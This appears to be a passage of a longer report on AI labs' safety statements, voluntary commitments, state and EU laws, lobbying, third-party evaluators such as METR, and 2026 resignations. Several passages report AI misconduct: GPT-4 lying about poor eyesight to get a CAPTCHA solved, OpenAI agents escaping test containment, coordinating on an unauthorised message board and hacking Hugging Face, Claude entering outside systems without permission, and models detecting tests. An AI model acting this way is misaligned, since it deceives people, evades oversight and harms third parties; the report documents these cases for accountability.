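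Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement, also signed a later open letter, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Nolan reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (2025) that celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders signed it too. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

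The leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign the superintelligence statement, according to a newsletter reprinted in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*. The newsletter names one current OpenAI employee who did, the researcher Leo Gao. He had more to lose than most signatories because he was publicly asking for a ban on something his employer was trying to build. The Daily Beast notes that the statement came with past warnings from Altman and Musk, so the organisers were supporting their demand with quotes from two men who had not signed it.

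The lab leaders signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 one, although the 2025 text is only eight words longer and its introduction has the same aim of creating common knowledge among experts and public figures. The obvious difference is that the 2025 text called for a prohibition, which would have stopped work that several of them had announced as their goal and covered the only product that Safe Superintelligence planned to sell.

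An executive could also have refused to sign for respectable reasons. The statement doesn't specify how broad a scientific consensus must be or who would measure it, so a few determined sceptics might keep a ban in force indefinitely. Developers can't always predict what a model will be able to do, so a regulator would struggle to decide which training runs the ban covered. A country that obeyed the ban might also fall behind one that didn't. These are good objections, but anyone who feared extinction and disliked the wording could have proposed better wording.

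Between 2023 and 2025, the heads of the three leading labs signed the text that required nothing of them, but not the two that would have restricted their work. Three texts are a small sample, and the choice of organiser could also explain the pattern, since the Future of Life Institute organised both of the texts they did not sign and the Center for AI Safety organised the one they did. But the restrictions were probably a bigger obstacle than the organisers, because Hassabis had signed the institute's open letter in 2015 and its Asilomar Principles in 2017, neither of which required a lab to stop anything.

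Lab employees have gone further than the one-sentence 2023 statement, but even *Pacing the Frontier*, their July 2026 statement, does not ask any company to slow down now (Fortune, 2026).

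## From voluntary commitments to laws, 2023–2026

Seven weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four other companies made more specific voluntary promises at the White House. Many of the same companies made further voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Legislators in Europe and some American states have since turned several of these promises into legal duties, sometimes against the wishes of companies that had made them.

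### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

The first seven companies made their White House commitments on July 21, 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies agreed to have staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming. They also agreed to share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining promises were to mark AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer.

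Where the 2023 White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful than any already released, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without the promised tests. They appoint nobody to check that the companies comply and set no penalty for a breach. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some promises called for outside oversight without saying who would do it. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended them to last until such rules came into force.

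Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, partly to share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's director named the same six members when he testified to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026), so xAI and Safe Superintelligence were still not members.

The Frontier Model Forum's members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent a year deciding what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum says in its *Progress Update* that members have shared all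 three kinds of information and that this has made their models safer.

That is plausible, because a lab that warns others about a hacker's method can expect warnings in return. Labs have less reason to tell competitors about their own embarrassing failures. The Forum can't fine a member that keeps quiet, and outsiders have to judge the system almost entirely from the Forum's own account.

### The Seoul commitments

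At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but governments had trouble enforcing the agreement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models.

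At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu. Each framework had to set the company's own thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

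As written, this is the strongest promise the leading labs have made together. It resembles the pause letter's demand, except that each company sets its own limit and decides whether it has reached it. Companies are asked to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check them, and the text sets no penalty.

More companies signed later, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Inflection among them, and notes that IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of document. The only visible consequence for these companies was a little bad publicity.

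A company can also publish a framework and later weaken it. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic gave its reasons in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. But the new policy seems to let Anthropic continue in some cases where the Seoul text would require it to stop. No one had the authority to object.

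### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using wording from the commitments. Each of the 16 companies earned a point for every question where the researchers found enough evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

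The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

The companies did best on marking AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92%. Companies that made no such content received the points automatically, which raised the average. The eight that did make it averaged 84%. The worst area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their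 models.

The study's main limitation is that it counts only what companies chose to publish, and they had promised public reports under just one of the eight commitments. A company might guard its model weights well and have good reason not to describe how. A low security score therefore shows that the public can't verify the promise, but the company may still have kept it.

Some scores are probably too generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what any company did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%, but the members also had more models to report on and more staff to write the reports.

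The safety frameworks that twelve companies had published, as promised in Seoul, did much worse on a harder test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A young industry can't be expected to match aviation, but a company could score 54% by copying the best existing framework on each criterion.

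Under most of the frameworks, a company "may consider" important steps such as pausing, but it is unclear who decides. Several measure a model's risk against that of competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry while every company followed its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and recommends that companies hire independent reviewers to check. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to do so.

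### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies had tried self-regulation long before AI labs did, and researchers could measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public began to distrust the whole industry. Five years later the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. It had more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could, for example, meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

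Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the rules, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox published their study of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions data from 1987 to 1996 weighted by each chemical's toxicity.

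Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in some of the statistical models, but that difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. This is good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at the members' falling pollution might have thought the programme was working.

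King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. If nobody enforces a program's standards, a heavy polluter can join to look like its cleaner competitors, and any member can do the paperwork but skip the expensive changes. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. An AI lab could similarly use a published framework to look careful, particularly if the public can't tell a strict framework from a vague one.

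King and Lenox contrast this with American nuclear power, where an industry institute seems to have reduced the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, they competed less, and a federal regulator backed the institute. The institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which shut down a plant in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders.

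Outside checks alone may not be enough. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have independent certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna studied 821 plants in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) and found no clear effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers examined how companies managed safety and pollution, and a company can have excellent procedures and still pollute. Likewise, an auditor who confirms that a lab followed its framework hasn't shown that its model is safe. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

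Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, but they compete at least as hard as chemical makers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the three labs planned to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight and that they modeled the body on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. But the law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them and answers to a federal agency. A body that labs could leave whenever they liked would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program.

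### What the labs lobbied for

OpenAI tried to soften Europe's AI law before it released ChatGPT. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had sent European officials a paper in September 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk system" and that the law should not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. This is a fair argument, because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and only the second use calls for strict rules.

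In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI. Eight days later, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI Act, which suggests that the company had not changed its mind since that paper. He withdrew the threat within two days. The final Act, passed in 2024, does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it sets separate duties for their developers and stricter ones for developers of the most powerful models.

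In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed legal requirements on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should make such rules and that the bill might drive companies out of California. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to any company doing business in the state, so leaving would not exempt them. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk said California should probably pass it, although xAI would have had to comply.

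Anthropic first asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including the removal of a provision that would have let the state act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Anthropic supported the bill more than OpenAI did, but by then it was weaker than the version Wiener had written. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

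In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or an agreement with a federal agency, and *TechCrunch* reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. Musk had supported SB 1047, but that December his company xAI sued California to block a separate law requiring developers to describe their training data.

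The disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic grew over a liability bill in Illinois. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill, which would protect AI developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Developers would qualify if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. A company that expects its technology might cause catastrophes has an interest in such protection, but victims would lose one of their few ways to make the company pay.

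In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that the company wanted binding federal law, which partly answers the complaint that labs want only voluntary rules. But in March 2025, OpenAI had asked the federal government to relieve companies of state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. If a national law replaced stricter state laws, OpenAI could have fewer duties than before. Support for a specific bill with penalties and outside inspectors would be much better evidence that OpenAI wants binding rules than its support for regulation in general.

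### The rival political funds

People from the labs have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's frontier AI bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds.

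In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. By October, the contest was less one-sided than it first appeared. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the previous quarter, while funds that favour safety rules had become a major source of money.

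Brockman helped write OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency to inspect AI labs, but later helped pay for a campaign against politicians who wanted much milder rules. He gave as an individual, so his donation doesn't prove what OpenAI wants.

### Whether the labs were trying to capture regulation

OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, even though an established lab could pay for audits more easily than a newcomer could. This was close to the opposite of what critics of the 2023 extinction statement had predicted, since they suspected that the labs wanted rules that would shut out competitors. The lobbying looks more like an ordinary attempt to avoid costs, though that may still be capture in Dal Bó's broad sense.

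The charge of regulatory capture is more serious against Anthropic because the company did support new laws. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups, had no reason to harm them, and would prefer a single national standard. The exemption is a strong answer to the claim about start-ups, because a company that wanted to keep small rivals out would not support a law that exempted most of them.

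Despite the exemption, Anthropic could still have gained an advantage over larger rivals. It already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so SB 53 required little new from it while making less forthcoming competitors publish the same things. That also made its endorsement weak evidence of its commitment to safety. But a law can help its supporters and still be good for the public, and few people would object to a careful manufacturer wanting its competitors to meet the same safety standard. Sacks would have a better case if Anthropic had sought requirements that only it could meet, but SB 53 contains none.

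### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

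California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

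| Law | Who enforces it | Largest fine | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | From January 2027 |

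The Illinois laws already in force cover particular uses of AI. One prohibits AI from providing therapy in place of a licensed professional, and another, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. These laws address real harms but do little to limit what a frontier lab trains.

Several of the voluntary practices are now legal duties. California requires large developers to have safety frameworks, which companies had promised in Seoul, and to publish reports on new models, which companies had promised the White House. European law requires red-teaming and the protection of model weights. Because companies had already shown that they could do these things, it was harder for them to call the new laws impractical. This is the best argument for the voluntary stage, although that stage also delayed binding rules by two years or more.

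The promise to stop did not become law in the same way. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law relies on disclosure. California lets each company choose its own thresholds. Europe's code goes further and allows signatories to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but they propose the standard for "acceptable" themselves, subject to Commission review.

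California's approach could also encourage vague promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The state would have almost nothing to enforce if a lab said only that it "may consider" pausing, rather than promising to pause at a precise threshold. The fines are also small. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A European fine could be much larger, at up to $900 million for a company with annual revenue of $30 billion.

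None of these laws is secure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though he can't repeal them himself. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The labs' newest promises, in the White House Accord of September 2026, are voluntary again. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports, however, that the administration was considering whether to give them legal force.

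## Staff who left to warn or to evaluate, and the letters they signed

Most of the duties in the new laws have little effect unless someone outside a lab can find out what happens inside it. Former employees can help, and not all of them start competing labs. Some have set up or joined organisations that test the labs' models. Others have told the Senate, the press or their followers on social media why they quit.

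### The Alignment Research Center and METR

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, a few weeks after Dario Amodei's group, and announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that April. He wanted to do theoretical research on how to make AI systems try to do what people intend, and did not present his departure as a protest. A small nonprofit could pay for this research with donations, so he did not need to raise billions of dollars as Anthropic did.

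ARC began testing other organisations' models under Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic gave her team access to early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before releasing the models in March 2023. The team tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and spread without human help. It connected the model to a program that could run code and delegate tasks to copies of the model, then examined whether the system could make money and set up more copies of itself. GPT-4 failed, although in one exercise it persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that the testers could not train the model further and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts. The failure was therefore weaker evidence about the product OpenAI sold.

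Barnes's team separated from ARC at the end of 2023 and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It soon had to correct people who thought it had audited the two models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had signed confidentiality agreements, so it was not free to share its findings with outsiders. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its results to affect a release.

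METR is now best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. It gives agents tasks that skilled people have been timed doing, and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Why donate?* reports that this length doubled about every seven months for six years, or more than a thousandfold overall. METR has since measured faster growth. In May 2026 it said that its tasks could not give reliable results for lengths above 16 hours, so even a specialist evaluator was struggling to keep up with the models.

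### How independent METR can be

METR needs a company's consent to see anything that isn't public, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR, and all but Amazon took part in its Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might start to operate without permission. METR has also reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, and OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR does not list xAI, which has one of the weakest safety records of the leading labs, as a partner.

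METR's funding gives it more freedom than most financial auditors have. Companies usually pay their own auditors, and one who is too strict may lose a client. METR has taken no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations, along with a small contract from the EU's AI Office. It also refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. But it accepts a lot of free access to the labs' models, which a lab could withdraw if it disliked a finding.

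METR also has indirect ties to Anthropic. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backers, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust while Barnes's team was still part of ARC. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for ARC in 2022. One of its chief executives at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and METR has enough donors to manage without one of them. But the people who worry about extinction from AI are a small community, and evaluators and the people they evaluate often know each other well.

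Confidentiality is probably a bigger limit. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy that cover, among other things, METR's access to models and its relationships with labs. Few companies would give METR access without such rules, but the rules also mean that the public has to trust METR about what it doesn't publish.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, analysed more than 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They found that around 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation is the best evidence that METR can publish findings that embarrass a lab. METR had far better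 access than it had to GPT-4 in 2023, but it still needed OpenAI's agreement.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose a lot of money by criticising it. Much of their pay was equity that vested, or became theirs to keep, over several years. When they left, they had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused or broke it, they could lose equity that had already vested. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later wrote to Sam Altman about the practice, noting that the ban applied "for the rest of their lives".

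Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out that OpenAI could also stop former employees from selling their shares. Equity in a private company is worth little to someone who can't sell it, so OpenAI could punish critics without formally taking away their shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He expected to lose about $1.7 million in equity as a result, most of what his family owned. His refusal suggests that he wasn't mainly after attention, which he could have got without risking so much money. He eventually kept the equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

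After Vox reported the terms in May, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Vox also found Altman's signature on company documents that let OpenAI take back equity. He may not have read them closely, but the threat could keep former employees quiet for years even if OpenAI never carried it out.

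In July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had banned criticism. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses because they conflicted with its mission, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped its terms, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies know a great deal about their models' dangers and have little duty to share it, which leaves employees among the few people able to hold them accountable. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and it is generally legal to build a dangerous AI model. The signatories asked the companies to make four promises:

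1. They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay that had already vested.
2. They would give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

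The fourth promise would be the hardest for a company to accept, because a mistaken employee could publish details that help a competitor or a hacker. The signatories tried to meet this objection by agreeing that staff should go through an internal process first, once an adequate one existed. But they did not define "adequate", and a company would probably consider its hotline adequate long before a frightened employee did.

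Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones all signed anonymously. The only named signatory still working at a lab was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. This is modest evidence for the letter's claim that staff feared retaliation, though some may have stayed anonymous just to avoid awkwardness at work. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

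One signatory, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Saunders (2024) said he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". He wanted companies to share the results of their safety tests and supported a bipartisan plan for an independent oversight body.

### What companies and legislators did about whistleblowers

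The companies largely granted the first demand. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Neither company agreed to tolerate the publication of confidential information as a last resort.

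Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a serious danger from AI even if nobody has broken a law. The signatories had complained that existing protections did not cover such reports. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect.

California's SB 53 protects staff who warn of a catastrophic danger, whether they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response to the report. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. The law also doesn't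 protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

European law comes closer to the fourth demand. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act, and they protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But a European employee must still have reason to think the company broke the law, so the rules don't help someone who thinks a legal project is reckless.

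### The resignations of 2026

Journalists sometimes treat every resignation from an AI lab as a safety protest. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) grouped four departures in one week of February as warnings about safety, ethics and speed, but two of the four were xAI co-founders who had not given safety as their reason for leaving.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, also resigned. In his resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He said he had seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. The letter appears sincere, but he did not say what Anthropic had done wrong, so outsiders have nothing to check.

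Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising. She said in *The New York Times* that she had deep reservations about the company's advertising plans and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Her complaint was about a business model, and someone could share it while thinking the risk of extinction is absurd. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* nevertheless reported her resignation and Sharma's together as departures by people who built safety guardrails.

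Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Oreskovic (2026) quotes her as objecting to surveillance of Americans without court oversight and to weapons that kill without human authorisation. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026) reports that Altman said he would amend the deal to prohibit spying on Americans, which suggests she had found a weakness in it.

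The resignations of the late summer and autumn were about losing control of AI. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was leaving the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, though not fake, and thought private companies should not be deciding on their own to build self-improving superintelligence. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

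Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and a campaign against the industry could only make them less valuable. So he gave up money to issue his warning and had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate it. That is good evidence that he believes what he says, but it doesn't make his forecast any more likely to be right.

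Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Benton thinks holding progress at its present pace could be a success, and that the technical means to do so can be built. But he doubts voters will demand this while they can't see what the labs are doing, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He chose METR because he wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

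Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR and turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He believed there was a "terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years and wanted more time to learn how to make models behave as intended. At METR he plans to study how training produces models with unwanted aims and whether current remedies are enough.

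David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in *The Atlantic* in October that he had quit. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method he thought unsuitable for more capable AI. He pointed to OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents during tests. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models.

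### Whether departures strip the labs of careful staff

By Hirschman's reasoning, each of these departures left fewer people inside to object. OpenAI in 2024 is the clearest example. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had cut the number of people working on the safety of future AGI there from about 30 to 16. He named eight who had left, besides Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Two months later Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, also left, and the company disbanded his team.

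Many of these people stayed in the industry, and at least five of the eight joined Anthropic, as Leike did. The industry lost little if careful people are equally useful at any frontier lab. But a team at Anthropic can't delay a release at OpenAI, and the world may be more dangerous with one cautious lab and several careless ones than with a few people willing to object at every lab.

It is also hard to tell whether departures cause neglect or result from it. Leike resigned after OpenAI had refused his team much of the computing power it had promised. If managers had already stopped listening, he and his colleagues could have achieved little by staying. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two years after most of the departures, which fits the idea that the company had lost people who might have prevented the attack. But Anthropic had hired many of those who left, and by September 2026 it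 had disclosed four cases in which Claude entered outside systems without permission during tests (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). Anthropic's incidents were less severe, which Benton attributes partly to luck.

The case for leaving is strongest for people who become evaluators. Barnes explains that labs increasingly rely on details of training to argue that their models are safe. METR needs people who understand those details, so it has to compete for staff with the labs, where most of them work. It lists only about 25 technical staff, while the leading labs employ thousands of people. Benton and Engels should therefore make a bigger difference to METR's work than their departures make to Anthropic's or Google's, unless they were unusually influential there. OpenAI lost a team when Brundage resigned, but he has since started a nonprofit to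 develop outside audits of frontier labs, which could provide another check on OpenAI.

People who leave only to warn have a harder time showing results. Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views, but according to Gizmodo, he admitted he was not revealing any secrets. What a former employee knows also goes out of date within months, as the labs train new models. Evaluators can keep learning for as long as companies let them in, and Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would make that access permanent.

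A warning from outside can also encourage people inside to speak. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. His figure is a personal guess, and other researchers put the risk far lower, some near zero. But his admission was more informative than anything in Coxon's post, because he still leads the work and would know if a plan existed.

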